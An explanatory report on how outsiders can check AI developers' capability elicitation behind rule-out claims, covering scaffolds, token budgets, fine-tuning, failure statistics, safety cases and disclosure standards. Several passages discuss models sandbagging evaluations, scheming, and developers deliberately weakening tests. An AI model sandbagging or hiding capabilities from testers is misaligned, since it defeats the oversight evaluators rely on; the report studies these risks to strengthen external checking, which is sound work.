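# Checking an AI Developer's Capability Elicitation from Outside the Company

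## What elicitation is and why outsiders need to check it

In AI testing, elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers do this by wording their prompts carefully, giving the model tools, letting it try repeatedly, or training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model did in a test and how well it could do with better elicitation.

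The gap matters most when the skill is dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, test them for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Each company has set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. When test results are low, the company may make a rule-out claim, meaning it concludes from those tests that the model does not reach a threshold. Anthropic made one about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, judging that the model does not cross its threshold for automating AI research. The reliability of such a claim depends on the effort that went into the tests, which people outside the company rarely see.

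### How the setup changes the score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model works on it inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For each attempt (one run at the task), the tester caps the inference compute, which is the computation the model uses while working. Testers often count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

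AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for models that can carry out the whole attack. In earlier work on two such simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

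A single attempt at this scale is cheap. AISI worked with the security firm Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A reliable estimate costs more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

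More compute raises scores on some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) but barely changes them on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with token budgets far larger than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, increasing it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens raised scores by 0.3 points.

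The same team let models submit more than one answer within an attempt, which raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the model was told whether each answer was right. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit worked, so a hacking test that withholds such feedback may understate what a hacker could get from the model.

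A new scaffold can matter more than any of this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. With a scaffold from a later project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

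Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples or tasks, can raise a model's test score from zero to expert level. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The version meant for release scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer. After the team trained it to comply, browse the web and solve biology problems, it scored higher than human experts. With the same training, it scored below the experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Taking the most common of many answers did not help on the two biology tests where the team tried it.

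Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether a capability was already in the model or was added. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, and notes that the model's score before fine-tuning can be the same in both cases. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a capability the model already has.

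### Three scaffolds, five models

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In June 2026 an independent researcher tried to isolate the scaffold's effect in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 139 questions from the first two of its three difficulty levels and gave each model three attempts per question with each scaffold. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data.

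In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Planner-actor-rater divides the work among three roles, and the rater can send an answer back for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, and the plan then goes into a fresh prompt with tool access. The table shows the percentage of the harder Level 2 questions that each model answered correctly, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

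| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

Opus has the largest spread, at 28 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold, which holds for GPT-5.5 but clearly not for Opus. No single scaffold was best for every model, since planner-then-executor was the best choice for Gemini and the worst for Haiku.

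The 28 points need careful interpretation because ReAct's scores reflect its tools as well as its loop. Its tools differed from those of the other two scaffolds, and included a full web browser where the others had a search tool. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and differed only in their prompts and the order of work. Between those two, Opus's score changes by about a point, while Haiku's falls by half. Prompts and the order of work alone can therefore halve a score, but a tester cannot tell in advance for which model. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort and shows whether a headline score depends heavily on the choice of scaffold.

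### What a failure leaves open

A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure may be the fault of either the model or the tester. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because more training or a new scaffold might bring success later. Developers accept this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model in September, describes the company's own evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

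A model can succeed at a test by relying on memory. In one exercise, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to exploit. Astra failed to exploit it, but recalled a different published flaw and got in through that. OpenAI therefore thinks the scores on that benchmark may be too high.

A failure to elicit a capability is meaningful evidence if the tester tried at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation as aiming for the capability that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of enhancement, though how much effort is enough remains an open question. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning for misuse by people but reject it for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

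All this matters for rule-out claims, but much less when a developer assumes that its model has passed the threshold and applies the safeguards anyway. OpenAI's handling of Astra in biology includes both kinds of case. The company's High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. On one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, experts set a mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, partly because it refused many questions, and 90% if every refusal counts as correct, so the true figure could be above or below the mark. OpenAI did not have to determine which, because it treated Astra as High and kept the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 likewise describes a general-release model with added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

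But OpenAI also concluded that Astra falls short of the next level, Critical, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. This rule-out claim is based on four tests. Astra came closest to the mark on predicting how well altered virus shells will package, where it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. A stronger scaffold or a larger budget might make a big difference here. An outside checker with limited time should spend it on this claim rather than on the High finding.

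### Why a score may be too low

The most innocent cause is error. Partway through Starace's experiment, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read. This affected 314 attempts, and counting them as wrong answers would cut Opus's score with planner-actor-rater from 84% to 70%. Developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures 19 days after publishing them because it found that it had misconfigured the test.

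Too little effort is probably the most common cause, and it need not be anyone's fault, because engineers' time is scarce. Starace notes that METR, an independent evaluator, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and put less effort into the rest.

A developer could also keep its testing weak on purpose by using a plain scaffold and a tight budget, leaving the model's refusals in place, or training the model to fail particular tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes active elicitation as a check against the last of these. The others are harder to detect from results alone, because a budget cap produces the same score whether the developer chose it to save money or to hold the score down.

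Finally, the model itself might recognise a test of dangerous skills and answer badly to hide what it can do. Deliberate underperformance in a test, whether by the model or by its developer's arrangement, is called sandbagging, and OpenAI found that Astra can do it when told to. A bigger token budget fixes a lack of effort but doesn't stop a model from sandbagging.

### What the developer stands to gain

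When a model passes a capability threshold, its developer takes on burdensome restrictions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and monitored every use of it as an agent. A lower score would have let the company avoid these measures. In this case, OpenAI adopted them before it had determined whether Astra reached the Critical level, and a month later it concluded that Astra did.

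Developers also have reasons to elicit capabilities thoroughly. High scores help sell models, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that the company also used in its safety assessment. Developers have commercial reasons to elicit hard on coding, hacking and research, but few on pathogens, because hardly any customers want that capability. Weak elicitation is therefore more of a concern in biology than in cybersecurity. Fear of embarrassment is another reason to be thorough in every field, because if someone finds a better technique after release, the developer may turn out to have released the model without sufficient safeguards.

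### Who checks from outside

Readers of public reports, such as journalists, academics and customers, see the least, because they have only the scores and whatever the developer chose to publish about the setup. Academic papers often omit even basic details of the setup. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published language model evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. System cards are often more detailed, but the transcripts, which record every prompt, output and tool call in an attempt, mostly stay inside the company.

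Government testing institutes can usually run the model themselves, sometimes before release. For example, Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model. But the institutes are limited by time and the quality of their access. When AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, it could not complete its tests of the model as an agent, and up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

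Independent evaluators' access depends on their agreement with the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had generous terms for Astra. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version and a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing. It also switched off its protective filters for the capability tests.

Regulators usually work from the documents the law allows them to demand. Few have the staff or equipment to test a large model themselves.

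Auditors examine the developer's work and give an opinion on it, but people still disagree about what auditors should see. In September 2026 Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that auditors might need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), internal evaluations, transcripts and incident reports. Above all, Chiodo said, they need to talk to the staff, because even a million documents don't help an auditor who has nobody to ask about them.

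## Stating the developer's claim so that it can be tested

An auditor who has the documents and can question the staff still needs a definite claim to check. "We elicited the model well" is too vague, because no result could prove it wrong. If an outside team later doubled the score, the developer could reply that its own effort had been good enough for its purposes. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly argue that when an academic paper omits details of the elicitation, its claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration.

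Small shortfalls in elicitation also compound. The same paper gives the example of a test that falls slightly short in nine ways, such as the choice of scaffold or tools. If each shortfall reduces the model's performance by 5% and the effects are independent, the test captures 63% of what the model can do. At 10% each, it captures 39%. Real shortfalls interact, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a developer should describe each part of its setup separately.

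### The parts of the claim

To make the claim testable, the developer has to say whom it is worried about, what those people could bring to the task, and what result would show that the claim was wrong. The table gives these details for an invented rule-out claim about hacking.

| Part | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of five people |
| Access | The released model through its paid interface, without the weights |
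| Skill | Able to run published attack tools but not to write new ones |
| Budget | 10 attempts at each network, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Tasks | Complete attacks on 20 simulated corporate networks |
| Score | Less than a 10% chance of breaking into any given network within the budget |
| Confidence | 95% |

An outsider can now dispute a single row, for example by arguing that such a group could hire someone who writes new tools. She can also test the claim as it stands by attacking the same networks on the same budget.

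Wallace and colleagues came close to this form in their study of gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for retraining models, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and perhaps a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. They used a relative standard, which was whether the retrained model would outperform o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. It did so on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and on none of the hacking tests.

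Google DeepMind left more parts of its claim unspecified when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They could not tell whether "model" included the scaffold, tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not state its level of confidence in the claim.

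### Inability arguments in safety cases

DeepMind's document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, so the argument amounts to a rule-out claim with its reasoning written out.

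*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how to construct such an argument for hacking. It starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims that test results can settle. One is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. To support this claim, the developer chooses hacking puzzles that stand in for the real attack, estimates how well people at each level would do on them, and shows that the model scores too low to provide that help.

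The bottom of the template has a separate claim about elicitation, which is that the testers drew out as much capability as the risk in question requires. This claim could be false because the testers made too little effort or the model sandbagged. As evidence of effort, the template calls for the transcripts and a written record of the elicitation, both open to independent review. Evidence of fine-tuning also counts.

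Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their template. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. The template also treats each claim as true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities instead. Finally, they assume without argument that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a low score.

Inability arguments may also work only temporarily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on them at first, but will have to argue from safeguards instead when models eventually cross the thresholds. OpenAI has already had to argue from safeguards for GPT-6 Astra at the High level in biology.

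### How much effort is enough

A developer can defend its elicitation effort by comparing it with the attacker's, showing that further effort brought little gain, or leaving a safety margin below the threshold.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in its post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that whether a developer's effort matches an attacker's depends on labour and skill. Suppose a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to try to get dangerous work out of a model. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too. Goemans and colleagues also scale the effort to the attacker, so limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, while sophisticated ones call for the best methods available.

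The comparison fails if the attacker has something the testers lack. For example, a government might fine-tune the model on its secret collection of software flaws. The comparison also goes out of date as methods improve, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. A developer can repeat its tests and respond to new methods if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has released.

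Under a rule of diminishing returns, testers keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until extra work yields little. Goemans and colleagues recommend doing this work on a separate set of practice tasks, and continuing until the testers find no more failures with trivial causes. Wallace and colleagues tried three more methods on hacking after their main round of training, and none added more than four percentage points. An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to guess what an attacker can do.

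A plateau shows only that the methods tried so far have stopped helping. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model delegate work to subagents. Testers can also mistake a slow start for a plateau. On AISI's simulated network attack, a tester who raised the token budget from 5 million to 20 million would still have seen no completed attacks, and might have stopped too early.

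A safety margin allows for capabilities that the testers failed to elicit. The developer sets its threshold below the level it considers dangerous, so that a model scoring just under the threshold would not become dangerous with a somewhat better scaffold. METR's template for a company safety framework sets its threshold scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety". Goemans and colleagues also fall back on a margin when they consider attackers with secret techniques or private data.

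The right size for the margin is hard to determine because it has to cover an elicitation gap that nobody has measured. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, a margin of 10 points would have been enough for GPT-5.5 but far too small for Claude Opus 4.7. A very wide margin, however, puts heavy restrictions on models that may not need them. Gaps that outsiders have measured on similar models are probably the best guide, though an imperfect one.

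### When the model acts on its own

Testers can match an attacker's elicitation only when there is an attacker, so Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, treat misuse by people separately from harm by a model acting autonomously. For misuse, they think a developer may be able to justify assuming that its elicitation was adequate. The developer can give its testers advantages the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and a model without safety training, while ordinary users get only monitored access.

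An autonomous model has no human baseline, and testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of what it can do. They could fall short because nobody has yet discovered the right method, or because the model is sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify the assumption for such a model. They want developers to publish such assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and they want regulators to halt development if the defence fails.

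Redwood Research makes much the same distinction and suggests why testers might miss an autonomous model's best performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that testers have trained to copy human demonstrations might therefore do worse than one that uses its own strategies.

A developer might answer that a model that fails even the easy steps of an attack, despite every kind of help, is unlikely to manage the whole attack alone. This argument is reasonable when the model is far below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model might find a route no human would take, and so cause the harm without the skills the test measures. That possibility is harder to dismiss as models become more capable.

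The review of DeepMind's safety case found a similar gap between test and deployment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case and lists a further open objection, that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model stealth that the tested model lacked. It finds a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relies mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards.

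### What repeated failures prove

Even with a good setup, a model may succeed only occasionally. Suppose it succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, this is about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A tester who stops after 10 attempts will probably miss a capability that an attacker with 100 attempts would probably find.

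When every attempt fails, the tester can still put an upper limit on p. The 95% upper bound, u, is the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − u)^n = 0.05. For large n, u is roughly 3/n, but for 10 attempts this approximation gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The last row of the table uses an example from *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a study of how training changes what models can solve.

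| Tester's attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on p | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 4% |

If the tester and attacker make the same number of attempts, the last column is always 95%, so a tester who sees no success has ruled out very little. To bring that figure below 10%, the tester needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. The invented claim above allows the criminals 10 attempts per network, so the developer would need 285 failures on each of the 20 networks, or 5,700 in all. AISI's long attempts cost about $10 each on average, so the testing would cost about $57,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

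The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws might manage that many, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

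Attempts are often not independent. If a tool is broken or the prompt leaves out a vital instruction, the tester may learn little more from 100 failures than from one. Attackers can learn from each failure and change their approach, which raises p. On a live network, defenders may notice the first attempt and block the rest, which lowers p. The bound also applies only to the setup that produced the failures, so a better scaffold could raise p well above the bound.

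*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) finds that the formula describes each task well but not the average over many tasks, because a few very hard tasks lower the average. Suppose a model has a 4% success rate on half the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average success rate is 2%, and applying the formula to that average gives 87% of tasks solved after 100 attempts per task, but the model will have solved only about 49%.

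Pooling failures can also hide a danger. If a model fails all 10 attempts at each of 10 tasks, the 100 failures suggest an average success rate below 3%. But the rate on any one task could be as high as 26%, and an attacker needs the model to succeed at only one task.

### Fixing thresholds and stopping rules before testing

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the scores can always set it just above them. If it can stop eliciting whenever it likes, it can stop as the score approaches the threshold and call the result a plateau. Writing down the threshold and the stopping rule before the first attempt prevents both.

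Even careful researchers can be inconsistent about a target. Wallace and colleagues give 75% as the target for their estimate of 367 attempts, but a figure caption about the same curve refers to 50%. This hardly matters in a research paper, but in a rule-out claim, whether a model that scored 60% passes would depend on which number the developer meant.

Testers can automate a stopping rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that keeps running attempts until it has estimated the success rate to a precision the user set beforehand. In nine trial settings, the software would have cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% without changing the overall conclusions.

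Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, because a single success may reveal a dangerous capability. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's software multiplies its uncertainty by five and so runs more attempts. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, though he tested this safeguard separately. The software sets only the number of attempts, so with a poor scaffold it will produce a precise estimate of a score that is too low.

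Researchers in other fields pre-register their studies to guard against claims that change after the results are known. They file a dated plan with a third party before collecting data. Gringras and Salahshoor pre-registered their audit, so readers can see that the data supported only two of their three confirmatory hypotheses. A developer could file the seven parts of its claim and its stopping rule with a regulator in the same way, under seal if the details are sensitive.

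A rigid plan could stop testers from following up a promising idea, so they can experiment freely on practice tasks and fix the plan only for the final test. If they find a better method during that test, they should use it, because a change that raises the model's score makes the test of a rule-out claim stricter. The plan needs to restrict only changes that could lower the score, such as reducing the budget or removing a task.

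## Deciding what the developer must disclose

To judge a developer's elicitation effort, an outsider needs to know what the developer did, as well as the plan it filed in advance. If she asks only for "the elicitation methods", the developer will probably send a paragraph saying that it prompted the model carefully and gave it tools. She will learn more from a disclosure schedule, a fixed list of facts that the developer supplies for every test behind its rule-out claim. Each item exposes a particular kind of weak elicitation.

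| Item | What the developer states | Weak elicitation it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version behind each score, and how it differs from the released one | Testing an early or weaker version |
| Active safeguards | Every filter and type of safety training in force, and any attempts to get around them | Safeguards that hide the capability |
| Prompts | The wording, and how the testers arrived at it | A first draft that nobody improved |
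| Scaffold and tools | The software, the tools and any known faults | A bare loop, or tools that were missing or broken |
| Fine-tuning | The data, the method and the amount of training | No fine-tuning, or training on data unrelated to the task |
| Attempts per task | The number, and how the testers combined them into a score | Too few attempts to catch a rare success |
| Token and time ceilings | The caps, and the share of attempts that reached them | Stopping the model before it could finish |
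| Staff hours | Hours spent on each test, and by whom | An impressive-sounding method that someone set up in an afternoon |
| Refusals | The number on each task, and how they count in the score | Mistaking unwillingness for inability |
| Variants tried | Every setup, including abandoned ones | A search that stopped early |
| Results under each variant | A score and its uncertainty for each setup | Reporting a weak setup when a stronger one scored higher |

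Some of these items are hard to interpret on their own. A cap of 10 million tokens may be ample or far too low, depending on how many attempts reached it. If most did, the score reflects the cap more than the model's ability. Staff hours are a rough measure of effort, since a specialist may achieve more in a day than a novice in a month, but a very low figure is still strong evidence of too little effort.

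The schedule also needs a rule for blank fields. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of records on how people have tested AI models, treats every absent field as "a claim not made". That is reasonable for a catalogue but too lenient for a developer under examination. A blank beside "tools" could mean that the model had no tools or that nobody recorded them, so the developer should have to write "none" if the model had none.

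Competent testers should already have most of these facts. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes from several countries, covers elicitation experiments and the tracking of results as ordinary steps in running an automated test. If a developer cannot say how many setups it tried, that is a reason to doubt its claim to have ruled out a capability.

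### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) turns a similar list into a reporting standard. The team took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies before releasing it. The standard applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, though the team thinks others could easily extend it to hacking or AI research. A developer's report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, which fall into six groups. Graders give no credit for information that is missing from the report, even if readers could find it elsewhere.

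Three of the criteria concern elicitation. A report that meets the minimum earns half a point.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's |
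| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How rigorous those attempts were, for example in time spent, or why there were none; where relevant, how far refusals affected the result |
| Methods | A list for each test, with brief descriptions of the prompting, the sampling of answers, the tools, the scaffold and any fine-tuning | The same in great detail, with the fine-tuning dataset, the process of designing prompts, the ceilings on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness |

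A developer has to disclose the ceilings only to earn full credit, so it could earn half a point for its methods without revealing that it had cut every attempt short. Staff hours are also largely optional. The safeguards criterion lists time spent as one way to describe bypass attempts, but staff time on elicitation in general appears only in a sample answer, in which an invented company reports six full-time researchers working for eight weeks. An outside checker should ask for the ceilings and the staff hours in every case.

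Three more criteria cover the scores. The report must give suitable summary statistics, usually the mean and the maximum, and must justify the choice for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues want the maximum because a single dangerous answer can do harm even if the average answer is useless. The report must also give a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and must state the number of runs for full credit. Finally, it must give results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that the developer tried none. Changing only how the testers sample answers usually does not count.

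STREAM grades the reporting, not the tests, so a developer that tried no alternatives can still earn full credit on the last of these criteria by explaining why. A company could run one weak setup, describe it perfectly and score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade means an outsider has enough information to start judging the elicitation.

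Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, put more weight on the circumstances of the test. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, the cards record constraints on the tester, such as limited computing infrastructure or access to datasets, and arrangements for independent review, such as audit trails. These facts help explain a low score. For example, a team might accurately report that it ran only short attempts, but a reader would also want to know that it lacked the computing power to run longer ones.

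### What a single score hides

STREAM includes an invented set of results that shows why the alternative conditions matter. The model is the same in every row.

| Setup | Mean score (95% interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods and limits, mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding, standard limits, mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding, extended limits, best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

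Suppose the developer had promised to treat any score below 60% as ruling out the capability, a threshold McCaslin and colleagues use in another example. A report with only the top row would look conclusive, because even the upper end of the interval is more than seven points below that threshold, but the bottom row is above it.

The 5.3-point gain from scaffolding could be chance, because the intervals are wide. The further 11.1 points come from two changes made together, extending the limits and switching to the best of five answers, so readers can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Another row, with extended limits and the mean of five runs, would have separated the two effects.

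For the best-of-5 score in the standard's model answer, the testers generate five responses to each question and use the answer key to keep the best one. A hacker gets similar feedback from the target, but someone following laboratory advice may need weeks of experiments to learn which of five protocols is right, so the score could overstate how much the model would help that person. The developer should therefore also report the mean score and state who or what picked the best answer.

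The format of a test can hide as much about a model's capability as the setup can. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement, possibly because both models were near the highest score it allowed. OpenAI chose that format before SecureBio had published its recommended method, so there is no reason to suspect a trick. Still, a schedule should cover any change to the test as well as to the model's setup.

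### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should always publish two sets of results. One comes from an unrestricted, or helpful-only, version of the model and shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. The other comes from the version customers use and shows whether the safeguards work.

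If the unrestricted model shows no dangerous capability and the restricted one refuses dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues consider even an open release of the weights likely to be safe. If the model lacks dangerous capabilities but complies with such requests, the developer can probably release it but should repair the safeguards before building a more capable model. If the model is dangerously capable but reliably refuses, it may be safe behind a controlled interface, provided the company secures the weights. If it is dangerously capable and complies, it needs stronger safeguards before any release.

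All this depends on good elicitation from the unrestricted version. If the testers underestimate its capabilities, a model that should stay behind a controlled interface looks safe enough to release openly.

The schedule has a separate line for refusals because a label such as "unrestricted" does not show how often a model refused. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. OpenAI gave two figures for GPT-6 Astra on laboratory knowledge, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as correct, which are much more informative together than either would be alone.

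Some people object that a developer that has shown its model to be incapable does not also have to show that it refuses, because a safety case needs only one sound argument. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second set of results helps the company prepare for later, more dangerous models. The objection has some force for a narrow rule-out claim, since only the unrestricted version's results matter for that claim.

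Another reason to want results from both versions is that the helpful-only version can score lower than the one with safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this happened with OpenAI's o1 on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's abilities. In such cases the helpful-only version is a poor guide to what the model can do, and readers can detect the problem only if the developer reports both results.

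Making an unrestricted version also creates the risk that someone will steal it. Bowen and colleagues recommend strictly limiting access to it, which seems sufficient for a company that already guards its weights.

### How much they disclose in practice

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. None met the criterion on elicitation methods. For the best-documented test in each report, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results reflect reporting practice at the time rather than a refusal to comply. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were becoming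 more detailed.

Companies' written promises vary more widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratings that the organisation SaferAI gave twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its elicitation would be comprehensive enough to match a real attacker's, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from zero to 77%, with Anthropic the highest.

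These ratings measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. OpenAI scored highest for its elicitation commitments, yet its o3 report did not meet STREAM's criterion on elicitation methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, found a similar gap over fine-tuning in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, but that its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. OpenAI has since published one example of such testing, in its work on gpt-oss.

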